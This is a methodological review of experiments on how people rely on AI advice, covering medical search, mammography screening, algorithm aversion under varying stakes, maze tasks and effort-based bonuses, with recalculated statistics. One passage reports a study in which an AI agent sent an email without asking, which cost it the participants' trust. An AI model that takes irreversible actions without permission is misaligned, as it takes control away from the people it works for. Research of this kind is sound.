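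When the AI was wrong, participants who saw unhedged answers gave the same wrong answer 67% of the time. People without AI got these questions wrong 35% of the time, so the advice accounts for only about 32 of the 67 percentage points that the simplest measure counts as overreliance.

Kim and colleagues chose medicine because following wrong advice is especially worrying there, and they acknowledge that people may behave differently when they ask about their own symptoms. Every participant received $5 regardless of their answers. Participants given unhedged AI advice used their own internet searches for only 19% of answers, compared with 93% in the group without AI. Somebody who had just found a lump might search much longer or might stop at the first reassuring answer, and the experiment cannot show which is more likely.

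### When a stand-in task misleads

An older experiment suggests that results can change even when the subject matter stays the same. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's explanations of how it judged their fat content. Some explanations gave similar meals as examples, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the proxy task, an artificial substitute for the real one, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other task, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and 65 of them saw explanations.

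In the proxy task, where people predicted the AI's decisions, 62% preferred the AI that gave examples. Among people making their own decisions, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. People predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both explanations, but when they made their own decisions and the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredient lists. A designer who followed the preferences of people making their own decisions would have chosen the explanation that led to more wrong decisions when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

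They attribute the reversal to mental effort. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its decision, but when making their own decisions they can skip the explanation and accept the advice. In a follow-up, 11 people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the examples, as in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay attention to explanations they would otherwise have skipped.

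This work does not support Johnson's use of it against simplified tasks in general, including mazes and toy datasets. Buçinca and colleagues compared two questions about the same meals, not a real subject with an invented one. Participants in all three medical studies made their own judgements, so none has the fault that Buçinca and colleagues identified. The food study also did not vary the stakes, so it does not show whether people would behave differently if a real patient's life depended on the answer.

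### What realism costs

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic experiments are costly and call for cheaper methods that still predict what happens in real use. Johnson says that studies with specialists are costly and often apply to only one specialty, and presents BLOCKIES as a supplement to them. The intensive-care researchers also call their method expensive and slow, but argue that testing people and AI together is currently the only reliable way to predict how they will perform.

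*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The trial shows that researchers can study AI in real medical decisions if they have good reason to expect it to help. But they cannot choose when the AI will fail in such a trial, and failures on cancers are rare because cancers are rare. This makes the trial an inefficient way to learn how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions, although it can establish whether AI-supported screening finds more cancers overall.

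Evidence on such errors therefore comes mostly from simulations, and Sánchez treats findings from simulated reading experiments as preliminary. The review concludes that relying on AI can impair doctors' performance, but that existing studies do not establish by how much or for how long.

Researchers can also use old cases without telling participants which ones they are. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers inserted old mammograms (breast X-rays) into the normal work of 14 radiologists. No radiologist reported noticing an inserted case, so they presumably read these images as if a woman were waiting for the result. They missed more cancers in this setting, where about 1% of cases were cancers, than when some of them read a set with many cancers in a laboratory. The study did not involve AI. A version with planted AI errors would be harder to justify, because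 an error that made radiologists distrust the system could affect how they read the next real patient's scan.

### Choosing cases by how the AI fails

A study of overreliance needs cases in which the AI is wrong, because otherwise a participant who accepts every answer looks the same as one who checks every answer. Random selection is a poor way to find such cases. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and each participant sees ten random cases, about 60% of participants (0.95 to the power of 10) will see no errors.

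The AI's errors must also be ones that could affect a patient's care. If the AI puts a healthy patient's risk at 4% instead of 2%, nobody will act differently, but a nurse may walk past a patient whose condition is worsening if the AI rates the risk as low. Participants should also have some chance of noticing the error, since otherwise a wrong answer may show only that the case was too hard for them. The intensive-care study meets both conditions, because its misleading predictions made emergencies look like non-emergencies in cases that participants could judge well on their own.

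The other two studies satisfy them less fully. In the search experiment, people without AI correctly answered 65% of the questions that the AI got wrong, so the errors were detectable. But Kim and colleagues counted all wrong answers equally, regardless of the harm each could cause. Johnson did the same in BLOCKIES, where a missed disease and an unnecessary treatment each count as one error. Neither score measures whether people catch the errors that would do the most harm.

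### When the AI fails too often

Choosing cases in this way makes the AI look worse than it is in use. It was wrong on 30% of the test cases in BLOCKIES and on 50% in the search experiment, which partly explains why people in the search experiment were less accurate with the AI than without it. Kim and colleagues also report accuracy separately for questions that the AI answered correctly and incorrectly, so readers can estimate the result for a more accurate AI. With unhedged AI answers, participants were right 88.5% of the time when the AI was right and 33.0% when it was wrong. Without AI, participants were right on 77.9% and 64.7% of those same sets of questions, respectively. If the AI is right on a share *a* of questions, expected accuracy is 88.5*a* + 33.0(1 − *a*) with AI and 77.9*a* + 64.7(1 − *a*) without it.

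| Share of questions the AI gets right | Expected accuracy with AI | Expected accuracy without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 60.8% | 71.3% |
| 75% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| 90% | 83.0% | 76.6% |

The first row differs slightly from the published averages because Kim and colleagues estimated the two sets of questions separately. The behaviour that made the AI harmful in the experiment would make it useful if the AI were right nine times out of ten.

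The calculation assumes that people would treat each answer the same way however often the AI failed, which is doubtful. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. If people expected the tool to fail as often for them as it had in the demonstration, using it would have been worth an average of 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. Bids fell less than this simple calculation suggests, perhaps partly because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. People may therefore be more suspicious of an AI system in a study full of errors than they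 would be of a mostly reliable one. If so, the table overstates how often they would catch a reliable system's rare mistakes.

The mix of patients can also distort behaviour. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists reread 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer for further tests and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the study, radiologists working without AI recalled 81% of the women with cancer and cleared 67% of the healthy women.

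Al-Bazzaz and colleagues believe that the readers gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and became readier to recall women. This can be rational. Suppose a mark on the image is ten times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. In a set where half the women have cancer, a woman with this mark has a 91% chance of having it. In ordinary screening, where six in 1,000 women have cancer, her chance is about 6%. If a needless recall is a tenth as bad as a missed cancer, the radiologist should recall her in the first setting but not in the second. But the readers may also have recalled more women because a needless recall in the study led to no biopsy and worried no patient. The original radiologists also had more information about each woman, so we cannot attribute the difference to the case mix alone.

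When the study radiologists repeated the task with AI advice, they recalled 75% of the women with cancer and cleared 86% of the healthy ones. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it. On its own, the AI missed 118 cancers and raised 15 false alarms. At the same error rates, in 1,000 ordinary screenings with six cancers, it would miss about two cancers and raise about 40 false alarms. The AI's wrong advice in the study was therefore mostly false reassurance, whereas in ordinary screening it would mostly be false alarms.

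One remedy is to weight the results by how common each kind of case is in practice. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* does this, and argues that comparisons between groups remain valid if every group sees the same mix of cases, although the absolute rates do not carry over. This is reasonable for comparisons within one kind of case, but an overall comparison can reverse when the mix changes. In the search experiment, a first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points on those it got right. With equal numbers of both, hedging raises overall accuracy by 2.7 points. If the AI were right 90% of the time, hedging at random would lower it by about 1.9 points. These estimates are uncertain. A system that hedged mainly when it was wrong should do better.

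## Telling participants that a decision is grave

The BLOCKIES experiment could not show what a description does on its own. To find that out, a researcher has to keep the payment fixed and change only what participants read. Economists at Ostfalia University in Wolfsburg, Germany, have tried this twice. Both times, students who read about graver consequences were more likely to turn down the adviser with the better record, though the second result is weaker than it first looks.

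### Six services with the same odds

In the first experiment, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, 2023) asked 143 students to imagine running a business that provides a service. The students chose an algorithm or human experts to carry it out, knowing that the algorithm succeeds 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Each student received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded. A card drawn from a pack of ten decided whether it did, with seven winning cards for the algorithm and six for the experts. Choosing the experts therefore cost a student 40 cents on average.

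Each student saw only one of six services. Three could have serious consequences: driving passengers, evaluating MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were milder: matching people on a dating site, choosing recipes for food boxes and forecasting the weather. The researchers measured algorithm aversion, defined as refusing an algorithm that one knows to be better. In the serious settings, 49.3% of students (35 of 71) chose the human experts, compared with 29.2% (21 of 72) in the mild ones. If the setting made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.014). Filiz and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to think harder, and so pick the better option, when more was at stake.

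### What else separates a scan from a recipe

The settings differ in more than gravity, so gravity may not be what changed the students' choices. Someone may refuse a self-driving car because they distrust such cars, and accept a computer's weather forecast because forecasters have long used computers. The students also had to believe the stated success rates. A 70% success rate is plausible for a forecast, but a driving service that failed on three trips in ten would be alarming whether a person or a computer drove. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differ in complexity, familiarity and moral weight, and that the rates may not have matched what students expected.

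They give two reasons for still attributing the result to gravity. They tested all ten ways of splitting the six settings into two groups of three, and only the split by gravity gave a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). The next closest was a split by how common automation already is (p = 0.056). But this method cannot separate two features that divide the settings in the same way. For example, drivers, doctors and lawyers generally need a licence to work, while matchmakers, recipe writers and weather forecasters generally do not. A split by licensing would therefore put the same students in each group and give the same p-value.

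The other reason is that students who rated their setting as graver chose the algorithm less often. They rated gravity from 0 to 10 before choosing, and each extra point went with a fall of 3.9 percentage points in the share choosing the algorithm (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3). Filiz and colleagues argue that this holds regardless of the setting. However, the ratings were not randomly assigned. Students who had just read about a brain scan or a criminal trial tended to give higher ratings, so anything else that puts people off the algorithm in those settings also affects this correlation.

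Such comparisons can be misleading. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a small study of an AI agent, 20 students trusted the agent much less in a moderate-stakes task, in which it sent an email, than in a high-stakes task, in which it identified a file. This does not show that higher stakes increase trust, because the tasks also differed in other ways. All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, and the paper attributes the loss of trust to irreversibility. The email also reached another person, whereas the students could check the file themselves before using it.

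### One decision with two descriptions

Critics at two conferences and a reviewer for the journal raised the same objection to the six settings. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) called it "certainly justified" in *When it really matters* and ran a new experiment with a single business decision in place of the six services. *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the final account of that experiment.

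In one experiment, 150 students imagined working in the management of a large company that faces a complex decision and lacks the expertise to make it. They could follow an experienced and highly respected management consultant, who succeeds in 60 of 100 such decisions, or a specialised computer program, which succeeds in 70. Half the students read that the decision was not very important and that turnover and profit would change only minimally either way. The other half read that success would improve both significantly, while failure would reduce them dramatically and threaten the company's existence. Students in both groups earned €1 if the decision succeeded and nothing if it failed. A random generator determined the outcome at the stated rates.

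| Students who chose the consultant | Minor consequences | Serious consequences | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 13 of 75 (17.3%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) | 0.056 |
| 99 business students | 6 of 52 (11.5%) | 17 of 47 (36.2%) | 0.008 |
| The other 51 (by subtraction) | 7 of 23 (30.4%) | 6 of 28 (21.4%) | not reported |

Among all 150 students, the serious description raised the share choosing the consultant by 13 percentage points. With so few students, the data are compatible with any increase from zero to about 27 points. Filiz and colleagues call the result significant at the 10% level, which is more lenient than the 5% most researchers use, so on its own the result is at most suggestive.

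### What the business students can show

Filiz and colleagues reject the hypothesis of no effect after reporting the stronger result for business students, who they say may be more familiar with such decisions. Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2026 article mentions a plan to analyse these students separately, and the hypothesis in both concerns all participants. The two p-values also seem to come from different versions of the same test. Recalculating them from the published counts gives 0.056 for all 150 students without a common correction for small samples, and 0.008 for business students with it. With the correction, the p-value for all students is about 0.085.

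An unplanned subgroup result is weak evidence because researchers who examine enough subgroups will eventually find a striking one by chance. This result is fairly robust, since its p-value of 0.008 would rise only to 0.048 if corrected for six ways of dividing the students. But readers can't know how many ways the researchers tried. The subgroup result also isn't a second confirmation, because the 99 business students make up two thirds of the sample that gave the weaker result.

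The other 51 students showed the opposite difference, although one of that size could easily arise by chance in so small a group. A rough calculation suggests that the contrast between business students and the rest is larger than chance would usually produce (p of about 0.02). Perhaps a description affects only people who can picture what it means for a company to collapse. That would matter for any study that gives laypeople a medical or legal story, but a new experiment would have to test it, with the comparison specified in advance.

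### Why risk aversion cannot explain the choice

It may seem natural that people become cautious and prefer a human when a company's survival is at risk. But caution favours the program. Both advisers can lead to only two outcomes, success or failure, and these are the same whichever adviser the student picks. Let u(S) be the value a person places on success and u(F) the value of failure. The program is then worth 0.7 × u(S) + 0.3 × u(F), and the consultant 0.6 × u(S) + 0.4 × u(F). The difference in favour of the program is

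0.1 × (u(S) − u(F)),

which is positive for anyone who prefers success to failure, however much they fear failure. A risk-averse person will give up some average gain to make a bad outcome less likely, but here the program offers both a higher average and a smaller chance of disaster. If 100 companies faced the serious version, about 40 would fail with the consultant and 30 with the program. Making failure worse increases u(S) − u(F), and so strengthens the case for the program.

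The imbalance between errors, which matters so much in triage, is irrelevant here because the student isn't choosing between two kinds of error. This is true even though the serious description makes the possible loss larger than the possible gain.

Something else must explain why some students preferred the consultant. They may have doubted that the 70% applied to such an exceptional decision. Or they may have felt that a manager deserves less blame for a failure after following a respected expert's advice than after following a computer's. In that case, failing with the consultant is less bad than failing with the program, and the formula no longer applies. The experiment did not test either explanation.

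Students earned €1 for success in both versions, so their own stakes never changed. Choosing the consultant cost them 10 cents on average either way, and a student who cared only about the money could have ignored the description. Filiz and colleagues kept the payment equal because they reasoned that students who saw only one version would not notice that the other paid differently. They propose a later experiment in which each person faces both versions and earns more in the serious one. The current experiment measures how people respond to a fictional company's losses, and some students may have chosen what they thought a responsible manager would choose.

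### Making danger felt

The psychologists Hösterey and Onnasch used virtual reality to make participants feel at risk themselves. In one experiment, 65 people wore headsets and repaired transmitters on an imaginary planet. In each round they identified the state of the atmosphere and, if it was harmful, coated a ramp with the right protective alloy before walking out on it. If the coating was wrong, the ramp began to crack, and participants who did not get back in time fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white. Each participant did 16 rounds at a height of half a metre and 16 at 70 metres.

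An automated aid helped with the diagnosis. For 31 participants it only narrowed down the possibilities, so they had to look up further readings. For the other 34 it gave the exact diagnosis and the right coating, so they could accept its answer without looking anything up, though the researchers had told them always to verify it. The researchers measured reliance mainly by how many of the readings needed for a sure diagnosis people looked up, and counted fewer readings as more reliance.

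Participants who received an exact diagnosis looked up more readings at 70 metres than at half a metre. They checked less as the session went on, but the decline was much smaller at 70 metres. A round took them 42.6 seconds on average at 70 metres and 38.7 seconds at half a metre. Even at 70 metres, they checked less than the group whose aid only narrowed the possibilities. Height made no difference to how much participants said they trusted the aid.

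Both aids were always right, so the experiment shows that a sense of danger makes people check more, but not that it helps them catch wrong advice. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that it does. Participants in that study also verified an automated aid more often on high-risk missions, and they became better at rejecting its wrong advice.

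These findings are compatible with those of Filiz and colleagues, because the participants had different options. People on the ramp could reduce the danger by checking, which is more worthwhile when more could be lost. The students in Wolfsburg couldn't check anything and had only a choice between two advisers. A grave situation may therefore make people more careful with a machine's advice when they can check it, and otherwise more inclined to prefer a human.

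The height experiment is also hard to classify as using either described stakes or participants' stakes. Participants received €15 or course credit however well they did, and nobody could be hurt, but they had an unpleasant experience to avoid. This makes it a better test of the claim that trust requires vulnerability. In a later experiment with the same set-up, Hösterey examined whether people's stated trust explained how a system's reliability affected their behaviour. Only one measure of trust, a single question, did so, and only when participants were at risk. That supports the claim but also suggests that trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing behaviour.

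### Checking whether a description worked

Researchers need to confirm that participants understood a description and took it seriously. In the business experiment, students answered control questions before choosing, including one about what would happen to the company if the decision failed. A correct answer shows that a student had read the text, but the student may still not have cared whether a fictional company collapsed. The 2026 article reports no rating of how serious the students found the decision.

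The 2023 experiment included such ratings, and they show why the researcher's own labels are not enough. The serious settings averaged 9.0 out of 10 and the mild ones 6.5. But students rated choosing recipes at 7.9, close to the 8.7 for assessing criminal files, although Filiz and colleagues described the possible consequences of choosing recipes as trivial.

A rating scale should also extend above the ratings participants are likely to give. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, confirms that the scale on which BLOCKIES participants rated importance ended at 5, which was the median in both groups. The description may therefore have failed, or it may have worked but had an effect that the question could not measure. Asking how bad a wrong diagnosis would be for the animal, on a longer scale, would have been more informative.

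Hösterey and Onnasch asked participants after the first and last set of rounds at each height whether walking over the ramp felt risky. The ratings were clearly higher at 70 metres but fell over the session, especially at that height. A single rating at the start would have overstated the risk that participants felt during most of the experiment. The effect of a written description may also fade when people make dozens of decisions after reading one paragraph.

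Asking about the parts of risk separately also helps. *How Can I Trust You?* defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be, and notes that driving researchers have asked people how safe they feel, how much they worry and how likely they think a crash is. For the business decision, a good check would be to ask students how bad failure would be for the company and, separately, how likely each adviser is to succeed. If the serious description changed only the first answer, gravity would be the best explanation for the students' choices. If it also made them doubt the program's 70%, they may have chosen the consultant because they thought he was more likely to be right. Asking how difficult and how familiar the decision seemed would show whether the description had changed those impressions too.

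The results can depend on when participants rate how grave a decision is. Rating gravity before the choice, as students did in 2023, draws attention to it and may strengthen its effect. If people rate it afterwards, they may choose a rating that justifies what they just did. A researcher can avoid both problems by having a separate group rate the descriptions without making the decision. Filiz and colleagues did something similar when they used a pre-test to select their six settings, although the settings still differed in other ways.

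Checks matter most when a description appears to have no effect. In an earlier experiment by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, which Filiz and colleagues cite, participants read about people whom an algorithm had wrongly denied a job or a loan. The severity of the consequences did not affect how strongly participants demanded a better algorithm. If participants in such a study rate the consequences as clearly worse in one version but behave the same in both, the stakes they perceived probably made little difference. If their ratings don't differ either, the study has not tested the effect of stakes.

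## A larger bonus in a maze experiment

Participants may not take grave consequences seriously when a researcher only describes them. A bonus for correct answers gives them something real to gain, and the researcher knows exactly how large it is. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied such a bonus from one cent to fifty in a task where people solved mazes with an AI's help.

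The bonus experiment was the fourth of five online studies with 731 participants in total. Earlier research had mostly attributed overreliance to mental shortcuts or misplaced trust, and some of it suggested that overreliance is almost unavoidable. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that relying on an AI is partly a choice, and that people accept its answer when checking it isn't worth the effort to them.

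### Effort against expected reward

The paper gives this model in words, but it is easy to write as an inequality. Let B be the bonus for a correct answer, q_r the chance of being right by simply accepting the AI's answer, q_c the chance of being right after checking it, and e the cost of the effort, expressed in money. Accepting is worth q_r × B on average, and checking is worth q_c × B − e. Checking is therefore the better choice when

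B × (q_c − q_r) > e.

Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time and a careful check always leads to the right answer. Checking then raises accuracy by 25 percentage points, so it earns an extra quarter of a cent on average with a one-cent bonus and 12.5 cents with a 50-cent bonus. The participants received $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, a quarter of a cent pays for less than one second of checking, and 12.5 cents pays for about 38 seconds.

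People can only act on how accurate they expect the AI to be. Nobody told these participants how often it was right, so they had to judge from a few practice mazes with feedback.

B also has to include more than money. The first three studies paid a flat fee, so if B were only money, the model would predict that nobody checked anything. Many participants did check, perhaps because they wanted to do the job properly or because they liked mazes, as a few said.

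### Making checks easier or harder

Each maze had four possible exits, and participants chose the one they thought could be reached from the start. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong. In most of the studies it was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed at random would agree with a wrong answer a quarter of the time.

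In Study 1, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. Without the path, people overrelied on the AI more in medium mazes (25 × 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 × 10). The path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in hard ones (50 × 50), where checking the answer without it takes much longer.

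Study 2 replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which people had to trace through the maze. They overrelied more with the directions than with the highlighted path, and about as much as people who received no explanation. Study 3 made the mistakes obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer, even though they earned no bonus for correct answers.

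These results fit the model well, but the choice of task may be part of the reason. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier begun two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because the effect did not appear to be large, and they report no figures. They believe the long passages were too easy to skim, and at least 17 of 57 people in one group mentioned skimming, scanning or searching. Even so, the effort of checking may matter less in ordinary reading than in a large maze.

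### One cent or fifty cents

In Study 4, 114 people worked on 50 × 50 mazes. Half saw the highlighted path and half saw only the AI's answer. Everyone earned $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, in random order. The described procedure implies 16 mazes per person, of which the AI got four wrong. Someone could therefore earn up to $4 from the eight mazes at the higher rate, as much as the basic fee. There was no penalty for wrong answers.

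People overrelied less with the larger bonus (estimated difference 0.93, 95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). Highlighting the path had a larger estimated effect of 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36), so making the check easier seems to have mattered more than raising the bonus fiftyfold. The model can account for this. If tracing a large maze unaided takes two minutes, the effort costs 40 cents at the participants' rate of pay, and even the larger bonus does not make it worthwhile. If highlighting the path cuts the check to 15 seconds, the effort costs 5 cents, which is worthwhile for a 50-cent bonus but not for a one-cent bonus.

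The model therefore predicts that the bonus matters more when people can see the path. Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the bonus and the path separately, so their results do not test this prediction.

They let everyone experience both rates because people judge a sum of money by comparing it with other sums. This makes an effect easier to detect but harder to interpret, because some participants may have saved their energy during the one-cent mazes instead of trying harder for 50 cents. People who saw only one rate might have behaved differently. The interval may also be too narrow, because the statistical model allowed for some people relying on the AI more than others but assumed that the bonus affected everyone equally.

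Lower overreliance does not necessarily mean more correct answers. Someone who sees the path cross a wall knows the exit is wrong but still has to find the right one. If they guess among the other three exits, they no longer count as overrelying, but they are right only a third of the time. Accuracy then rises by about 0.08 instead of 0.25, and with a 50-cent bonus, the check is worth about 4 cents instead of 12.5. Study 4 reports overreliance at the two rates but not accuracy.

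### What the estimate of 0.93 means

Readers could easily take 0.93 to mean a drop of 0.93 percentage points, which would be a tiny effect for a fiftyfold increase. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of Study 1, even defines overreliance as a percentage and reports the same estimates as the later paper. Both papers also call their statistical models "linear", which suggests the results are in the original units.

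The estimates can't be percentages, because two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points. In Study 3, the interval for the difference between the group with the blue path and the group without any explanation runs from 5 to 154. The estimates can't be proportions between 0 and 1 either, because the difference between easy and medium mazes in Study 1 is almost 4.

The appendix gives the formula for each model but doesn't name a scale. The numbers look like log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds here are the number of wrong answers a person accepts for each one they reject, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. This would explain the very wide interval in Study 3, where nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong answer. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the data put almost no upper limit on the difference.

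If the scale is log-odds, the larger bonus divided the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 2.5 (e to the power of 0.93), with an interval from 1.5 to 4.3. The change in percentage points depends on the starting rate. A person who accepted 50% of wrong answers with a one-cent bonus would accept about 28% with a 50-cent bonus. A starting rate of 80% would fall to about 61%, and a rate of 10% to about 4%. The effect is substantial for people who often overrely, but the interval leaves its size quite uncertain.

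### Putting a price on effort

The bonus is one side of the inequality, and the cost of effort is the other. In Study 5, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to measure the cost of effort by adapting cognitive effort discounting, a method from psychology. A researcher offers a person a choice between a harder task for a fixed reward and an easier one for less, then adjusts the smaller reward until the person has no preference. The difference between the two rewards is how much the person will give up to avoid the harder task.

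The 76 participants chose between two versions of a maze task. The harder version gave them only the AI's answer and paid 100 credits. The easier version added an explanation and paid less, starting at 50 credits. This offer was meant to rise when a person chose the harder version and fall when they chose the easier one. After five choices, the researchers subtracted the final offer from 100 to estimate how much the person valued the explanation. If the final offer was 60, the explanation was worth 40 credits to that person.

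People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones (95% interval 5 to 29). The other comparison used only medium mazes, and people gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions (10 to 28). On medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so the second difference is about 1.9 cents per maze.

The published rule for adjusting the offer contains an error. Someone who takes the easier version at 50 credits next sees an offer of 25, as intended. If they take the easier version again, the offer should fall further, but the formula raises it to 37.5. Someone who always chose the easier version would finish at about 33 credits instead of about 2. The error may be only a misprint, since the paper describes the procedure as a search that halves the remaining range each time. If the experiment used the printed formula, it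 underestimated how many credits some people would give up to avoid effort.

The price also reflects more than effort if people earned the credits only for correct answers, as the paper indicates. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time without an explanation and 95% with one, and does not mind the effort. They would accept 84 credits instead of 100 for the version with an explanation, because 0.95 × 84 is about the same as 0.80 × 100, and so would give up 16 credits purely to be right more often. To isolate the effort, a researcher could pay for each completed maze regardless of the answer, although people might then stop trying.

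Despite these problems, the method expresses effort in money, which a bonus alone does not, so a researcher can compare the effort of checking with what checking earns. If people value the effort of a check at about 2 cents, a bonus that makes the check worth a quarter of a cent will probably change their behavior little, while one that makes it worth 12.5 cents has a good chance of changing it. Study 5 did not measure exactly this effort, because participants chose between two kinds of help. A closer test would be to ask participants how much less pay they would accept to submit the AI's answer unchecked.

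### Paying people to work without the AI

A bonus can also reward the work itself. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) starts from almost the same inequality. In its version, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task alone. Without a penalty for errors, accepting is better when the AI's chance of being right is at least the person's own chance minus e/B. If a correct answer earns 6p and solving takes effort worth 1p, e/B is about 0.17. Someone who would be right 70% of the time should then accept an answer that is 55% likely to be right, because accepting earns 3.3p on average and solving earns 3.2p after subtracting the effort.

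Holstein and colleagues conclude that overreliance can be rational even for people who know exactly how good they and the AI are. It is rational for the person who would have to make the effort, but the mistake may harm somebody else, as it harms a patient when a busy doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI.

They tested a remedy with 180 people, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted pictures, choosing from 16 categories. For each picture, they saw the AI's answer and one of four confidence levels, then chose whether to accept the answer or solve the picture themselves.

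One group earned 6p for every correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus a fixed bonus of 3p if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves. The third group also earned 3p, but its bonus was 6p on the 15 pictures where the AI's confidence was below 50% and nothing on the rest. Everyone could earn at most £1.80.

The same maximum bonus gave people very different incentives to solve a picture. The table shows average earnings, minus 1p for the effort of solving, for a person who would be right 70% of the time.

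| Payment | AI 80% likely to be right | AI 40% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | accept 4.8p, solve 3.2p | accept 2.4p, solve 3.2p |
| Fixed bonus | accept 2.4p, solve 3.2p | accept 1.2p, solve 3.2p |
| Varying bonus | accept 2.4p, solve 1.1p | accept 1.2p, solve 5.3p |

With the fixed bonus, this person should ignore even a perfect AI, since accepting can never earn more than 3p. Holstein and colleagues meant the bonus to make always solving and always accepting equally profitable. They assumed that solving would take 20 seconds, so someone who solved everything would finish only 15 pictures. But the fixed-bonus group solved most of its pictures and still finished 26.9 on average, or one every 11 seconds. At that speed, and if the AI was right 50% of the time, as the researchers assumed, solving everything would earn about 81p and accepting everything 45p.

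### Less reliance, but not always where it helps

Holstein and colleagues measured reliance as the share of AI answers, right or wrong, that people accepted without trying to solve the picture. That share was 0.505 without a bonus, 0.130 with the fixed bonus and 0.199 with the varying one.

They had chosen ten pictures that the AI got right and most people in an earlier study got wrong, and ten that the AI got wrong and most of those people got right. On the other ten, people and the AI were about equally good.

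| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Varying bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the AI's answer** | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| AI better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Equally good | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| People better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| **Correct final answer** | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| AI better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Equally good | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| People better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

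Both bonuses reduced reliance most on pictures where the AI was the better judge. The fixed bonus lowered reliance by about 44 percentage points on those pictures and by only 7 on pictures where people were better. Only the 7-point fall is a clear reduction in overreliance, because the AI was wrong on all the pictures where people were better.

The overall figures overstate how much reliance fell. With the fixed bonus, the overall rate of 13.0% is lower than the rate for any of the three kinds of picture, which is impossible for an ordinary average. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to people whose behaviour they could estimate more precisely, which under their formula meant those who almost never or almost always accepted the AI's answer. A simple average of the three rates gives about 48% without a bonus, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the varying one, which is still a large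 fall.

Some of the drop in accepted AI answers also came from participants who chose to solve a picture but then entered the answer the AI had just given them. Several said that they did this to collect the bonus. The rate of such matching answers was 45.4% with the fixed bonus and 17.3% without one. Some matches must be honest, because participants and the AI would often reach the same answer independently. If accepted and matching answers are added together, the share of final answers that agreed with the AI was only about 7 to 9 percentage points lower in the fixed-bonus group, depending on whether the matching rate refers to all pictures or only to solved ones. Kim and colleagues defined reliance in their search experiment as a final answer that matched the AI's, and by that measure the effect of the fixed bonus would have seemed fairly weak.

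The accuracy of people and AI together changed little, falling by one percentage point with the fixed bonus and rising by one with the varying bonus. Holstein and colleagues report both differences as highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with groups of 60. The gain from the varying bonus was 0.09 standard deviations, which in an ordinary comparison of two groups of that size gives a t-value of about 0.5, well within chance. They report 5.04. The weighting may have made the data seem far more precise than they were. Even the 7-point gain on pictures where people were better would not be significant in an ordinary comparison, though the overall fall in reliance would be.

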